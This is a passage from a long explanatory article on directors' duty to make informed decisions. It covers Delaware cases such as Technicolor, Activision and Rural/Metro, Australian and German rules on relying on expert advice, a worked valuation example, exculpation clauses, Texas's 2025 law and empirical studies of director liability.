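- Most directors knew little or nothing about the sale before they arrived at the meeting.
- The terms made a better offer after signing unlikely.

Chancellor Allen doubted that the board had been properly informed, but in 1991 he ruled for the directors because Cinerama had not proved that it had lost anything. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in 1993. It held that the board had been grossly negligent, and that once a stockholder proves this, the directors must prove that the deal was entirely fair, without the stockholder having to prove a loss. When the case returned to Allen, he found that the deal was entirely fair. The price was more than double the stock's price before the takeover interest began, the chief executive had bargained for it, and Goldman Sachs and experienced lawyers had advised the board. The Supreme Court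 agreed in 1995.

Technicolor's board had better advice than Trans Union's, but the larger difference between the cases was procedural. The Trans Union majority found the board uninformed and went straight to ordering damages for any shortfall in price. Under the Technicolor rulings, an uninformed board can still defend the deal as a whole. The outcome gives directors only limited reassurance about the price. Cinerama asked a court to value its shares in a parallel case, and in 2005 the Supreme Court finally set the figure at $28.41, partly because that valuation had to include the effect of Perelman's plans for the business.

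### Approving an unfinished agreement

A board can meet often and get plenty of advice but still not have the final agreement when it votes. This became a legal problem in Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard, the video game company. Activision's directors met repeatedly with bankers and lawyers over several weeks, and in January 2022 they approved a draft merger agreement. As the Delaware Court of Chancery recounted in *Sjunde AP-fonden v. Activision Blizzard, Inc.* (2024), the draft left the price blank and used a code name for the company. It referred 45 times to a disclosure letter that lawyers were still writing. It also lacked the surviving company's charter and did not settle what dividends Activision could pay during the regulatory review, which might take years. The board left the dividend question to three of its members and never looked at a later version of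 the agreement.

A Swedish pension fund that owned Activision shares argued that the merger statute, section 251, requires the board to approve the version of the merger agreement that the parties will sign. Activision replied that lawyers commonly finish such documents after the board has voted. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick found considerable support for the fund's reading but did not need to adopt it. She held that the board must, at a "bare minimum", approve an essentially complete agreement, because directors cannot sensibly recommend a merger whose essential terms they have not reviewed. She let the claim proceed, but she was ruling on the fund's allegations before any evidence and did not decide whether the directors had broken the law.

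Activision's lawyers cited the footnote in the Trans Union case that excuses directors from reading every word of a contract. McCormick answered that not reading every word is different from not having access to all the material terms. The distinction is useful well beyond mergers. A director can reasonably skip pages only if the pages exist and someone could have answered a question about them.

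The ruling alarmed deal lawyers because it put the validity of mergers in doubt, not just the liability of directors. Validity does not depend on gross negligence, so a merger that does not comply with the statute may be invalid however careful the board was. The legislature responded within five months. Section 147 of the Delaware Code now lets a board approve a document "in final form or in substantially final form", and in many cases ratify it later with effect from the original vote. The official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024) explains that all the material terms must either be in the document or be determinable from other information that the directors know or have received.

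On that reading, leaving the price blank would probably do no harm if every director knew it was $95. The dividend limit is different, because nobody had agreed on it when the board voted. The same bill dealt with some of the other gaps. DarrowEverett's *How New Delaware Amendments Impact Stockholder, Merger Agreements* explains that disclosure schedules no longer count as part of a merger agreement unless the agreement says so.

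The new section makes approval easier without changing what directors must know. The Delaware General Assembly stated that the section does not alter their fiduciary duties. A later ratification can correct formal defects in an approval, but it cannot change what the directors knew when they gave it.

Microsoft and Activision then obtained a court order validating their merger under another repair provision, section 205, but the claims against the directors continued. In October 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss them in a second *Sjunde AP-fonden v. Activision Blizzard, Inc* (2025) decision. The fund alleged that the chief executive, Robert Kotick, had rushed the sale to save his job after a sexual harassment scandal. The board had recently approved a long-range plan with growth scenarios that implied a value of $113 to $128 a share. McCormick thought it conceivable that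 the directors knew about both Kotick's motive and the plan and still accepted $95 a share to serve his interests, which would be bad faith.

### Gross negligence in the 2025 amendment

Until 2025, the gross negligence test existed mainly in judges' opinions. That year, an amendment to section 144 of the Delaware Code added the term to the statute. Disinterested directors' approval now protects a conflicted transaction only if they gave it without gross negligence. The section does not define the term, so the courts' definitions presumably apply.

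The amendment was controversial. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes that many people saw it as an attempt to keep companies that were thinking of leaving Delaware. A stockholder challenged it under the state constitution, and in February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld it in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), including its application to earlier transactions.

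Two Court of Chancery rulings in the following months show how the condition works. *Ayers v. Foley*, decided on June 15, concerned a $50 million equity grant to a company's founder and non-executive chairman, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026). The stockholder cited shared board seats and joint investments in sports teams, but failed to show that most of the board was too close to the chairman. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor* explains that the new protection and an exculpation clause together meant the stockholder had to allege bad faith to sue without first asking the board to do so.

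*Dodiya v. Franklin*, decided on August 26, reached the opposite result. The chief executive of Whole Earth Brands had leaked confidential information to his father's company during the sale of the business. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) recounts that the board knew of his conflict and a disinterested majority approved the deal, but the directors had not taken steps to guard against the conflict. The court thought it reasonably conceivable that they had been grossly negligent, so the defendants could not use the protection to end the case early. Goodwin's *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026) concludes that a disinterested majority vote is not a mere formality.

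The exculpation clause freed the five outside directors, and only the claims against the chief executive and the executive chairman survived, as Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* reports. Gross negligence, which used to matter mainly to the directors who had been careless, can thus now also strip a conflicted colleague of protection. That gives the colleague a reason to want a well-informed board, an incentive that may prove more effective than the threat of damages that almost nobody pays. But *Dodiya* will not settle what counts as gross negligence in an ordinary sale. Vice Chancellor Lori Will called the alleged facts "a striking breakdown in corporate governance", and the blog post *Takeover Statutes* (2026) suggests that the ruling may therefore offer ordinary sellers little guidance.

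### Australia

Australia has written the RJR Nabisco idea into legislation. Under section 180(1) of its Corporations Act 2001, directors must show the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. Section 180(2) treats a business judgment as meeting that standard if the directors act in good faith for a proper purpose, have no material personal interest, rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests, and inform themselves about the subject "to the extent they reasonably believe to be appropriate".

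The wording follows a formula of the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model rules. It shifts attention from the information to the director's belief about the information. A director can miss an available and important fact and keep the protection, if it was reasonable to think that the inquiries already made were enough. In *ASIC v Rich* (2009), a case about the collapse of the telephone company One.Tel, Justice Austin listed what bears on whether the belief is reasonable:

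- the importance of the decision;
- the time available and the cost of finding out more;
- the director's confidence in the people looking into the matter;
- the state of the business and other demands on the board's attention;
- whether material information is reasonably available.

Delaware judges weigh much the same considerations, but Australian directors are more exposed. Their underlying duty is ordinary care, not merely avoiding gross negligence. In Justice Austin's view, directors must prove the four conditions, whereas in Delaware the stockholder must rebut the presumption. An Australian company cannot free its directors from this liability in advance, and a public regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), can sue them without waiting for a shareholder to do so.

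*ASIC v Healey* (2011) is the leading example of what the duty to be informed requires directors to read. The 2007 accounts of the Centro group, which owned shopping centres, classified about A$1.5 billion of one company's short-term debt and about A$500 million of another's as long-term. They also left out US$1.75 billion of guarantees that the group had given after the balance date. A company must repay or refinance short-term debt within a year, so the misclassification hid the group's most pressing problem just before credit markets froze. The auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, did not catch the error in the accounts that management had prepared, and the directors approved them.

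Justice Middleton of the Federal Court found that all of the directors had breached their duty. They did not need an accountant's training, but they had to read the accounts, understand them and compare them with what they already knew. Their own board papers had shown large debts falling due. The directors pointed to the volume and complexity of their papers, and he answered that a board can control how much information it receives. He accepted that directors may delegate and take advice, but held that they could not let other people's work replace their own attention to a document the law required them to approve. The chief executive paid a A$30,000 penalty, and the non-executive directors received only a formal declaration that they had breached the law.

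Section 180(2) did not protect the Centro directors, because whether accounts classify a debt correctly is not a business judgment. The accounting standards determine the correct classification, and a court can check it. A Delaware court applying the gross negligence test would probably not have held the same directors liable, since the managers and the auditor had also missed the misclassification. But Justice Middleton's approach is hard to fault on the facts, because he asked the directors only to notice that a document contradicted something they knew.

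### The factors across the cases

The table lists what courts considered when deciding whether approval was informed. The Activision entries are allegations or undisputed background, not findings after a trial. A dash marks a factor that played no major part in the ruling.

| Factor | Trans Union | Technicolor | Disney | Activision | Centro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None of the subject | Little or none for most directors | Two of four members had worked on the terms | Weeks of briefings | Routine annual approval |
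| Time | Two hours | One special meeting | About an hour, with other business | Many meetings over several weeks | — |
| Documents | None to study | — | Summary of terms, no table of possible payouts | Draft without price, disclosure letter or dividend terms | Full accounts, and board papers that contradicted them |
| Questions asked | Almost none about price | — | Some discussion of the terms | None about the rush to sell | None about the misclassified debts |
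| Alternatives | Not explored before the vote | No prudent search | — | Talks with others cut off by an exclusivity agreement | — |
| Advice | Lawyer hired the day before, no banker | Goldman Sachs and lawyers | Pay consultant, not at the meeting | Bankers and lawyers throughout | Managers and auditor, who missed the error |
| Written record | Minutes omitted the conditions directors later claimed | — | Poor | No board review of the final agreement | — |
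| Result | Grossly negligent; settled | Grossly negligent, but deal fair; no damages | No breach | Claims allowed to proceed | Breach |

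## When may directors rely on an expert's report?

Delaware lets directors rely on an outside expert if they do so in good faith, reasonably believe that the question is within the expert's competence, and chose the expert with care. Australia and Germany go further and expect directors to examine the advice themselves. Boards need some rule that allows reliance, because part-time directors cannot audit the accounts, survey a mine and value a subsidiary themselves. But if the rule is too generous, directors can approve decisions without exercising their own judgment.

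### The words of section 141(e)

Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code gives directors a reliance safe harbour. They are "fully protected in relying in good faith" on the company's records and on "information, opinions, reports or statements presented to the corporation" by its officers, employees or board committees. The protection also covers material presented by "any other person", such as a bank or a law firm, on matters the director "reasonably believes are within such other person's professional or expert competence". The company must have selected that outsider "with reasonable care".

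Good faith means that the director honestly trusts the report. A director who knows that a valuation uses an outdated sales forecast, and keeps quiet, fails this condition even if a respected bank prepared it. The condition also explains why Delaware courts refuse to protect blind reliance, even though the section does not expressly require directors to check anything.

Someone must also have presented the report to the company, so a banker's remark to one director over dinner would presumably not count. A spoken report can qualify, but it has to address the question before the board. The statements of Trans Union's two executives did not, so their fellow directors could not rely on them.

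The competence condition depends on what the director reasonably believes, so an honest and reasonable mistake about an expert's qualifications does not remove the protection. Competence is also specific to a subject. A board can rely on a geologist's estimate of how much ore is in the ground, but it would find it harder to justify relying on the same geologist's forecast of the copper price in ten years.

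The words "by or on behalf of the corporation" allow managers to choose the adviser. This is convenient, but it also lets an executive who wants a deal pick the bank that will evaluate it. The conditions on competence and selection apply only to outsiders, so a board does not have to show that it chose its own finance chief carefully. However, directors who knew that the finance chief was not competent to advise them would find it hard to claim good faith.

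A director who meets the conditions is not liable for relying on the report, even if it was badly wrong. Lawyers disagree about who can use this defence. Uebler writes in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that the Court of Chancery has confined it to disinterested directors in duty of care cases. He argues that it should also protect directors with a personal interest if they reasonably relied on an expert in good faith. The wording of section 141(e) supports him, since it refers to any "member of the board". But directors who stand on both sides of a deal could then use an expert's letter to avoid liability.

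### Six ways to defeat the protection

In *Brehm v. Eisner*, the 2000 appeal about Michael Ovitz's contract with Disney, Chief Justice Veasey explained what a stockholder has to allege when a board had expert advice. The board's expert was Graef Crystal, a pay consultant. Soon after Ovitz left, Crystal told *Slate* that he wished he had made a spreadsheet of what Ovitz would collect if Disney fired him. He told another publication that nobody had quantified the severance. The stockholders based their claim that the board was uninformed on those two remarks.

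The Court of Chancery had dismissed the suit, partly because Crystal had not considered the figure critical at the time. Veasey called that reasoning "inappropriately simplistic" at so early a stage. He accepted that the possible cost was material and that Crystal or the board could have worked it out. But the stockholders had themselves alleged that the directors relied on Crystal, so the court presumed that the directors had relied on him properly, and an expert's later regrets could not rebut the presumption. The stockholders needed specific facts showing, for example, one of the following. (The illustrations are invented.)

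1. The directors did not in fact rely on the expert. They voted on Monday, and the report arrived on Wednesday.
2. Their reliance was not in good faith. They knew that the company had given the expert false sales figures.
3. They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence. They asked a pay consultant whether a merger would be taxable.
4. The company did not choose the expert with reasonable care, and the directors were responsible for that. They hired the chairman's nephew without asking what he had valued before.
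5. The board overlooked something material, available and so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said or left out. They bought a factory on an engineer's praise of the machines, and nobody asked whether the seller owned the land.
6. The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud. They paid $50 million for a business that everyone in the room knew was worthless.

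The ground about obvious omissions matters most for the duty to be informed, because it is the only one that can succeed against honest directors with a competent, well-chosen expert. Under this ground, directors who hire an expert are still partly responsible for deciding what to ask. But it is hard to establish, since the complaint about Disney's missing severance calculation still failed as drafted.

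Stockholders also have to find these facts before a court will let them take testimony. Veasey suggested that they ask to inspect specific company records under section 220 of the statute. He let the Disney stockholders file a new complaint, which the Delaware Supreme Court later said survived in May 2003 because the trial court wanted a complete factual record. The directors won the trial that followed.

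### Australia's independent assessment

Byrne explains in a journal article that until 1999 Australian courts had no separate rule on reliance and considered it as part of whichever duty the director had allegedly breached. Section 189 of the Corporations Act now covers reliance on information or advice from employees, professional advisers, fellow directors and officers, and committees on which the director did not serve. The director must believe on reasonable grounds that an employee is reliable and competent, so directors must consider the quality of their own staff as well as that of outsiders.

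The director must then rely in good faith and only "after making an independent assessment" of the information or advice. If these conditions are met, the court presumes that the reliance was reasonable unless the other side proves that it wasn't. According to Mondaq's *Crown directors dealt a winning hand as ASIC backs off*, a director does not rely in good faith if, for example, they give the adviser incomplete information to get the desired answer or acknowledge the advice without genuinely considering it.

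An independent assessment can't require directors to redo the expert's work, because then they wouldn't need the expert. Under the section, the assessment depends on the director's knowledge of the company and the complexity of its structure and operations, so a director who has spent twenty years in the business should notice more than a newcomer.

A case about the financial advice firm DASS illustrates what can satisfy a court that a director properly relied on advice. The law firm MinterEllison had based its advice on certain assumptions, and the regulator, ASIC, argued that a director named Ryan knew they were wrong or was wilfully blind to the possibility. If ASIC had proved this, the advice would not have protected him. But Ryan gave detailed evidence covering his whole time as a director, and the court found that he had assessed the advice independently and relied on it in good faith,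 according to the law firm Holding Redlich. It helped that he could explain his thinking, which a director who had merely filed the advice would have struggled to do.

The Centro directors, who approved accounts that hid short-term debts, had no such explanation. Johnson Winter Slattery's *The Centro decision* suggests that they would have stood a better chance if they had noticed how the accounts classified the debts and accepted management's assurance that lenders would refinance them, even though the accounts would have been just as wrong. No court has tested this law firm's reading, but it fits the statute because the directors would at least have assessed something.

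Section 189 helps directors only with the duty of care and diligence, according to legal advice published by the Australian Institute of Company Directors, AICD (2023). It also gives less protection than Delaware's "fully protected" standard, because the other side may still prove that the reliance was unreasonable.

### Germany's plausibility check

Germany's Federal Court of Justice set stricter conditions in 2011 in the ISION case, named after the company involved. The company had borrowed some of its own shares from a shareholder. Its management board wanted to issue new shares to the shareholder, who would pay for them by giving up the right to get the borrowed ones back. The board asked a law firm whether this was lawful. The firm wrongly said it was, and the court still upheld the claim against a board member.

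Strohn (2012), in *Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung?*, contrasts the ruling with a 2007 decision in which a managing director escaped liability. The director had asked an auditor whether his company was insolvent, the auditor wrongly said no, and the director kept making payments that the law forbids an insolvent company to make. Bad advice can therefore excuse a director in Germany, but only under four conditions.

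The director must **fully disclose** the company's circumstances to the adviser and hand over the necessary documents. A director who leaves out a fact because they wrongly think it irrelevant will usually not be excused, so Strohn recommends discussing with the adviser what the adviser needs. The opinion should also record the facts it is based on.

**Independence.** A lawyer who drew up a plan cannot provide the independent check on it. Although lawyers have a professional duty to propose lawful plans, Strohn expects them to defend their own work when asked to review it. If an independent reviewer objects, the director must drop the plan or commission another review, and may not simply return to the more favorable opinion. A company's own legal department can count as independent, and Mondaq's *Increased liability for board members* reports that a Munich court takes the same view. Strohn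 also puts great weight on how the board words its question, because "how could we do this?" leaves lawyers free to answer, while "we are doing this, please confirm that it is legal" tells them what the board expects.

**Competence.** The expert must be qualified to advise on the specific question, not just in the general field. Strohn gives the example of a lawyer specialising in residential tenancies, who could hardly advise on a difficult question about shares.

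The **plausibility check** is a director's own test, as a layperson, of whether expert advice is coherent, complete and consistent with known facts. It is meant to stop directors from hiding behind a courtesy opinion, which Strohn likens to a fig leaf. The director must read the opinion thoroughly and consider whether it makes sense. If it runs to several hundred pages, the director should demand a summary.

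Directors have to prove that they met these conditions, whereas in Delaware the stockholder has to prove that the reliance was improper. Strohn therefore advises directors to write down why they found an opinion plausible. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2021) says that the opinion must be in writing, but Strohn would accept oral advice on a hard question under severe time pressure that the director did not cause. Both agree that a director is not responsible for the adviser's fault, so a director who has met all four conditions is not liable even if the advice was wrong.

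ISION is strict partly because it concerned a mistake about the law, which the board had no discretion to break. German law has a separate business judgment rule for commercial choices. But the insurer VOV (2022) extends the plausibility check to technical and business advice, and tells supervisory board members who have doubts to question the adviser or get a second opinion. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, likewise has boards ask whether anyone has critically reviewed the assumptions behind a decision and checked them for plausibility.

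### What a layperson can check

Strohn finds it easier to say what makes an opinion implausible than what makes one plausible. His warning signs are contradictions, no mention of the higher courts' rulings, visibly superficial work, and a conclusion that favours one of several competing interests without explaining why. A director can spot most of these without legal training, but noticing a missing ruling takes some idea of which rulings the opinion should mention.

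A director can also compare the report with what the board already knows, and the Australian court required only this of the Centro directors. Anyone can also check whether the expert answered the question the board has to decide. For example, an engineer may report that a bridge can carry forty tonnes when the board needs to know whether it will last thirty years.

The check is better at catching careless or dishonest advice than a skilled expert's mistakes. A layperson has almost no chance of noticing that a coherent, complete and well-written opinion uses the wrong method. The legal question in ISION was difficult, and rereading the opinion probably would not have revealed the answer. The conditions on competence and independence have to address the risk of skilled experts' mistakes by making them less likely.

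### Questioning a valuation

Fairness opinions are a good test of these ideas, because boards rely on them for their largest decisions and few directors could produce one. The bank normally starts with management's forecasts. It estimates the company's value in several ways:

- It discounts the forecast cash flows to what they are worth today.
- It looks at how investors price similar listed companies.
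- It looks at what buyers paid for similar companies in past deals.

Each method gives a range. If the offer falls within or above enough of the ranges, the bank's internal committee approves a short letter calling the price fair as of the letter's date, and the bankers show the board slides with the numbers. In the letter, the bank usually also states that it relied on the company's information without verifying it. It doesn't state that the price is the best available. Often the bank receives much of its fee only if the deal closes.

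The discounted cash flow method involves the most judgment. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so at a discount rate of 10% a payment of $110 in a year's time is worth $100 now. Suppose a company without debt has 20 million shares and expects $60 million of free cash next year, and that this sum then grows at a constant rate for ever. Adding up all the discounted payments gives a simple formula:

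value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 3%, the company is worth $60 million ÷ 0.07, or about $857 million, which is $42.86 a share. The table shows how the value per share changes with the two rates.

| Discount rate | Growth 2% | Growth 3% | Growth 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $42.86 | $50.00 | $60.00 |
| 10% | $37.50 | $42.86 | $50.00 |
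| 11% | $33.33 | $37.50 | $42.86 |

Suppose a buyer offers $40 a share. With a discount rate of 11% and growth of 2%, the offer is a fifth above the company's value. With 9% and 4%, it is a third below. The forecast for next year is the same in both cases, and a competent banker could defend every rate in the table. A director who sees only the word "fair" can't tell how close the decision was.

Most directors can't say whether 10% is the right discount rate, which depends on interest rates and on how risky the business is. But they can ask questions like these:

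- **How far would the assumptions have to move before the price was unfair?** The offer values the company at $800 million, which is $60 million ÷ 0.075. It is therefore fair on this method only if the discount rate exceeds the growth rate by at least 7.5 percentage points. The directors can ask the banker to defend that one number.
- **Does the growth rate match our own plan?** If the board approved a plan in March with growth of 4% and the bank used 2% in June, somebody should explain what happened in between.
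- **Could the company really grow like that for ever?** A company that always outgrew the economy would eventually be larger than the economy. At 8% growth and a 10% discount rate the formula gives $150 a share, which should make anyone suspicious.
- **How much of the value lies in the distant future?** With rates of 10% and 3%, about 72% of it comes from cash that arrives more than five years from now. A detailed five-year forecast can make such a valuation look more solid than it is.
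- **Who wrote the forecast, and what does that person gain from the sale?** A chief executive whom the buyer has promised to keep on has a reason to be gloomy about the company's prospects as an independent business.
- **Did the bank change its assumptions between drafts?** New information is a good reason for a change. The arrival of a low bid isn't.

Real valuations use more inputs, but they are sensitive to these two rates in much the same way. Asking the questions takes a few minutes.

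### When the adviser wants something else

Directors who ask questions like these assume that the adviser will answer honestly, but the adviser to the directors of Rural/Metro, an American ambulance company, had reasons not to. In late 2010 a special committee of the board hired RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, to help sell the company. Potter Anderson's *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* recounts that an affiliate of the private equity firm Warburg Pincus completed the purchase on June 30, 2011, at $17.25 a share. The stockholders sued over the sale.

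*RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (Delaware Supreme Court, 2015) describes the bank's interests. While RBC was advising Rural/Metro on its sale, a larger ambulance business was also for sale, and RBC hoped to lend to its buyer. Advising Rural/Metro made RBC more attractive to the larger business's bidders, who might want both companies. RBC had told the committee that it would like to offer loans to Rural/Metro's bidders, but not that it planned to use the assignment to win work on the other sale. Running the two auctions at the same time also kept some likely bidders away from Rural/Metro. Later, while the board was deciding on Warburg's offer, RBC was asking Warburg for a role in financing the purchase.

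These interests led RBC's bankers to revise their valuation in ways that made Warburg's price look better. The directors received their first valuation analysis on the night they approved the sale, shortly before a meeting that began at about eleven. They had never seen the earlier drafts, so they could not compare the analysis with them. The trial court later put the company's fair value at $21.42 a share, $4.17 more than the stockholders received.

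The board's failures began before that night. Because this was a sale of the company, the court applied enhanced scrutiny rather than the more lenient business judgment rule. It held that the directors had breached their duty of care by failing to supervise the sale and their adviser's conflicts. A board must take an active part in identifying its bankers' conflicts and responding to them, though it need not investigate the bankers continuously. If it agrees to work with a conflicted adviser, it must watch that adviser especially closely. A rule against all conflicts would leave boards with worse advisers, because some banks have useful knowledge from working with every buyer in an industry.

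Under section 141(e), directors can keep their protection even if an adviser hid a conflict from them, because trusting that adviser may still have been reasonable. They are more likely to lose it if they knew of a conflict, or could have learned of it by asking an ordinary question, and did nothing. Rural/Metro's directors could have asked RBC to list every fee it hoped to earn from any bidder in either auction. They could also have paid a fixed fee to a second bank, one with no loans to sell, to check the valuation. They did hire a second bank, Moelis, but most of its fee also depended on a sale.

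RBC had to pay the stockholders nearly $76 million for aiding and abetting the directors' breach. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (2016), the court found that the bank had "knowingly participated" in the breach. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2015) notes that Delaware's highest court had never before held a financial adviser liable to shareholders in this way. RBC wanted the damages divided between itself and the directors, who had settled before trial, but the court excluded those directors whom the company's exculpation clause would have freed from paying.

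## Did holding directors liable make boards better informed?

There is no direct evidence, because nobody measured how much directors knew about their decisions before and after the Trans Union judgment. The threat of liability was also short-lived. The judgment came in January 1985, and from July 1986 Delaware companies could free their directors from paying damages for the same kind of carelessness, which nearly all of them did. Researchers have instead studied who pays when stockholders sue, how share prices moved, what fairness opinions are worth and what boards do in their meetings. The judgment probably changed how boards take advice on a sale and how they record it, but there is little evidence that it made directors understand their decisions better.

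### The insurance alarm and section 102(b)(7)

Companies insure their directors against the cost of defending and settling lawsuits, and many people would not join a board without that cover. After the judgment, this insurance became scarce and very expensive. *Good Monitoring, Bad Monitoring* (Grinstein and Rossi, 2014) cites estimates that premiums rose by 191% in the quarter of the ruling and by more than 900% in total. The ruling can't explain the whole rise, because American insurers were also raising prices and withdrawing cover for doctors and town councils, to whom Delaware merger law didn't apply. Still, Delaware's legislators feared that good candidates would refuse to serve. According to the official summary of their bill, directors without insurance might also avoid "making entrepreneurial decisions".

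The bill became section 102(b)(7), which lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter. As the Delaware Code's *Contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024) now has it, the clause can remove a director's personal liability for "monetary damages for breach of fiduciary duty", with these exceptions:

- breaches of the duty of loyalty;
- acts not in good faith, intentional misconduct and knowing violations of the law;
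- unlawful dividends and share repurchases;
- transactions from which the director drew an improper personal benefit.

That leaves mostly the duty of care, including the duty to be informed. The clause is optional and doesn't cover anything directors did before the company adopted it.

Companies quickly made use of the Delaware law that let them limit directors' liability for damages. *The Relevance of the Duty of Care Standard in Corporate Governance* (Bradley and Schipani, 1989) found that 94% of Delaware companies amended their charters in immediate response. Stockholders had to approve these amendments, and did so by large majorities even though they were giving up their own right to damages. Most other states soon passed similar laws. Vick's *Cooking Caremark?* calls the clauses "ubiquitous".

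With such a clause, Trans Union's directors would probably have owed no damages. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom (Del. 1985)*, a Delaware court today would probably not impose liability on those facts even without one, because judges have kept the doctrine but apply it more leniently.

### What a stockholder can still do

An exculpation clause protects directors only from money damages. If a board approves a merger without informing itself, a stockholder can still ask for an injunction, but only until the deal closes. The stockholder in *Gimbel* sought one to stop the sale of Signal's oil subsidiary. A judge may hesitate to grant an injunction when there is no rival bidder, since the stockholders could lose their premium if the buyer walks away.

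The clause could not protect officers, the executives who run the company, until August 2022. It can now protect certain senior officers, but not in a suit brought on the company's behalf. A finance chief who carelessly misinforms the board may therefore have to compensate the company. If the stockholders sue for their own loss, as they did in the Trans Union case, the clause can protect the officer.

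Claims of disloyalty and bad faith also remain open, like those that survived against Activision's board in 2025.

The law firm Mintz (2022) points out that exculpation removes the damages but not the breach, so a lawyer, accountant or banker can still be liable for aiding it, as RBC was in the Rural/Metro case. Oddly, the adviser can end up paying for a failure by the board that costs the board nothing. But this gives bankers a reason to make sure directors are informed, which may be more effective than threatening directors who know they are insured.

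### Texas removes the claim itself

In 2025 Texas enacted Senate Bill 29, partly to attract companies from Delaware. The governor signed it on May 14, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins in *New Texas Law Enhances Executive Protections, Streamlines Disputes, and Expands Litigation Control* (2025). The law codifies the business judgment rule as section 21.419 of the state's Business Organizations Code. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), courts must presume that directors and officers acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and in obedience to the law and the company's governing documents.

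So far this resembles *Aronson*, but here a stockholder must do more than rebut the presumption and prove a breach of duty. The stockholder must also prove that the breach involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an ultra vires act (one beyond the company's legal powers). The complaint must describe those circumstances in detail.

That list does not include gross negligence. If Trans Union were a listed Texas company today, a stockholder could prove that its board was grossly negligent and the claim would still fail. Directors in Texas still have a duty to be informed, but nobody has a claim against them for a merely careless breach of it.

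Unlike Delaware's clause, which removes only damages, the Texas section removes the cause of action. Its wording therefore seems to rule out injunctions against directors too, though Texas courts will have to settle that. The section applies automatically to companies with listed voting shares, and others can opt in. It also protects officers, including in suits on the company's behalf, where Delaware's clause does not protect them.

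Two other changes make it harder to find out how a board informed itself. A listed company may set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of its shares, for anyone suing on its behalf. In a $10 billion company, 3% is $300 million of stock. Stockholders also can no longer inspect emails and text messages as company records, unless the message affects an action by the company. Emails and texts are often the best evidence of what a director asked and what a manager answered.

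### How often directors pay

Court records rarely show who paid a settlement, so for *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Black, Cheffins and Klausner searched cases and news stories and also ran a telephone survey. They wanted to find every case from 1980 to 2005 in which an outside (non-executive) director of an American public company had personally paid damages or legal costs. They interviewed senior partners at 24 law firms that represent plaintiffs and 67 that mostly represent defendants or insurers, as well as executives at eight insurers and seven insurance brokers.

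The three researchers found thirteen cases in 26 years, while investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone. Ten of the thirteen cases involved failures of oversight. The researchers also found twelve trials in which stockholders sought damages for their own losses from outside directors under corporate law. The stockholders won four, and directors paid personally in only one, the Trans Union case.

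Even that case may be less of an exception than it looks. Black and colleagues point out that Trans Union, like nearly all public companies, had promised to reimburse its directors as far as the law allowed. The law allowed it here if the directors had acted in good faith, and the buyer took on the promise when it bought the company. Robert Pritzker described his family's payment for the directors as a moral duty, but Black and colleagues infer that the family may have disputed the obligation and that the directors' gifts to charity were a compromise.

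Directors are at real risk of paying damages themselves mainly when the company is insolvent, the likely damages exceed its insurance, the stockholders have a strong claim under securities law, and the people most at fault have money. WorldCom's twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million after its collapse, and ten at Enron paid $13 million to settle a similar suit. Both suits were about false accounts rather than a board voting without enough information.

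The survey relied partly on memory, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed some early cases. It also counts payments, which are a poor measure of deterrence because directors thought the risk was much higher than it was and would have acted accordingly. Lawsuits also take up time and damage reputations, whoever pays. Still, damages can hardly have been the main thing keeping boards careful after 1986. *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, by the same researchers, compared several countries and found that directors outside the United States also very rarely paid personally, despite large differences in legal rules.

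### What share prices show

The judgment bound only companies incorporated in Delaware. If investors expected it to improve boards, Delaware companies' shares should have risen relative to other companies' shares when the news came out. Economists call this kind of test an event study.

In an event study, Bradley and Schipani found no real effect on share prices. They also found no significant reaction on the days when the exculpation bill moved through the legislature. Delaware shares did fall in the week around the date the statute took effect, but the statute was already public knowledge by then.

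Grinstein and Rossi suspected that the average hid opposite effects. They started with 960 companies worth more than $100 million each, excluding banks, utilities and other regulated businesses. They matched each of 352 Delaware companies with the company closest in size that was in the same industry but incorporated elsewhere. They then split the pairs by whether investors valued the industry highly relative to its assets, which they treated as a sign of growth prospects. The table shows how much better or worse the Delaware companies did than their matches.

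| Industry | Three days after the ruling | Eight days after | Two months around the 1986 statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| High growth | −1.0% | −2.6% | about +1% |
| Low growth | +1.0% | +1.3% | about −3.5% |

Their explanation is that fear of lawsuits makes managers invest less. Suppose the best amount for stockholders is *g*, and a manager who enjoys running a bigger company invests *g* + 1. If the threat of liability multiplies the manager's perceived cost of investing by *m*, investment falls to (*g* + 1) ÷ *m*. When *m* is 2, investment in a slow-growing industry where *g* is 1 drops from 2 to 1, the best amount for stockholders. Where *g* is 5, it drops from 6 to 3, and the company misses good projects.

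The result held up in several checks. Grinstein and Rossi compared the gaps with those over other three-day periods in the previous year, and the low-growth gain ranked in the top 1% and the high-growth loss in the bottom 3%. A lower Delaware court had approved an important takeover defence at about the same time, which could have moved prices by itself, so they repeated the test on companies whose managers owned so much stock that a takeover was unlikely. The figures were similar. However, the low-growth gain came mainly from small companies and was mostly insignificant once they weighted companies by size.

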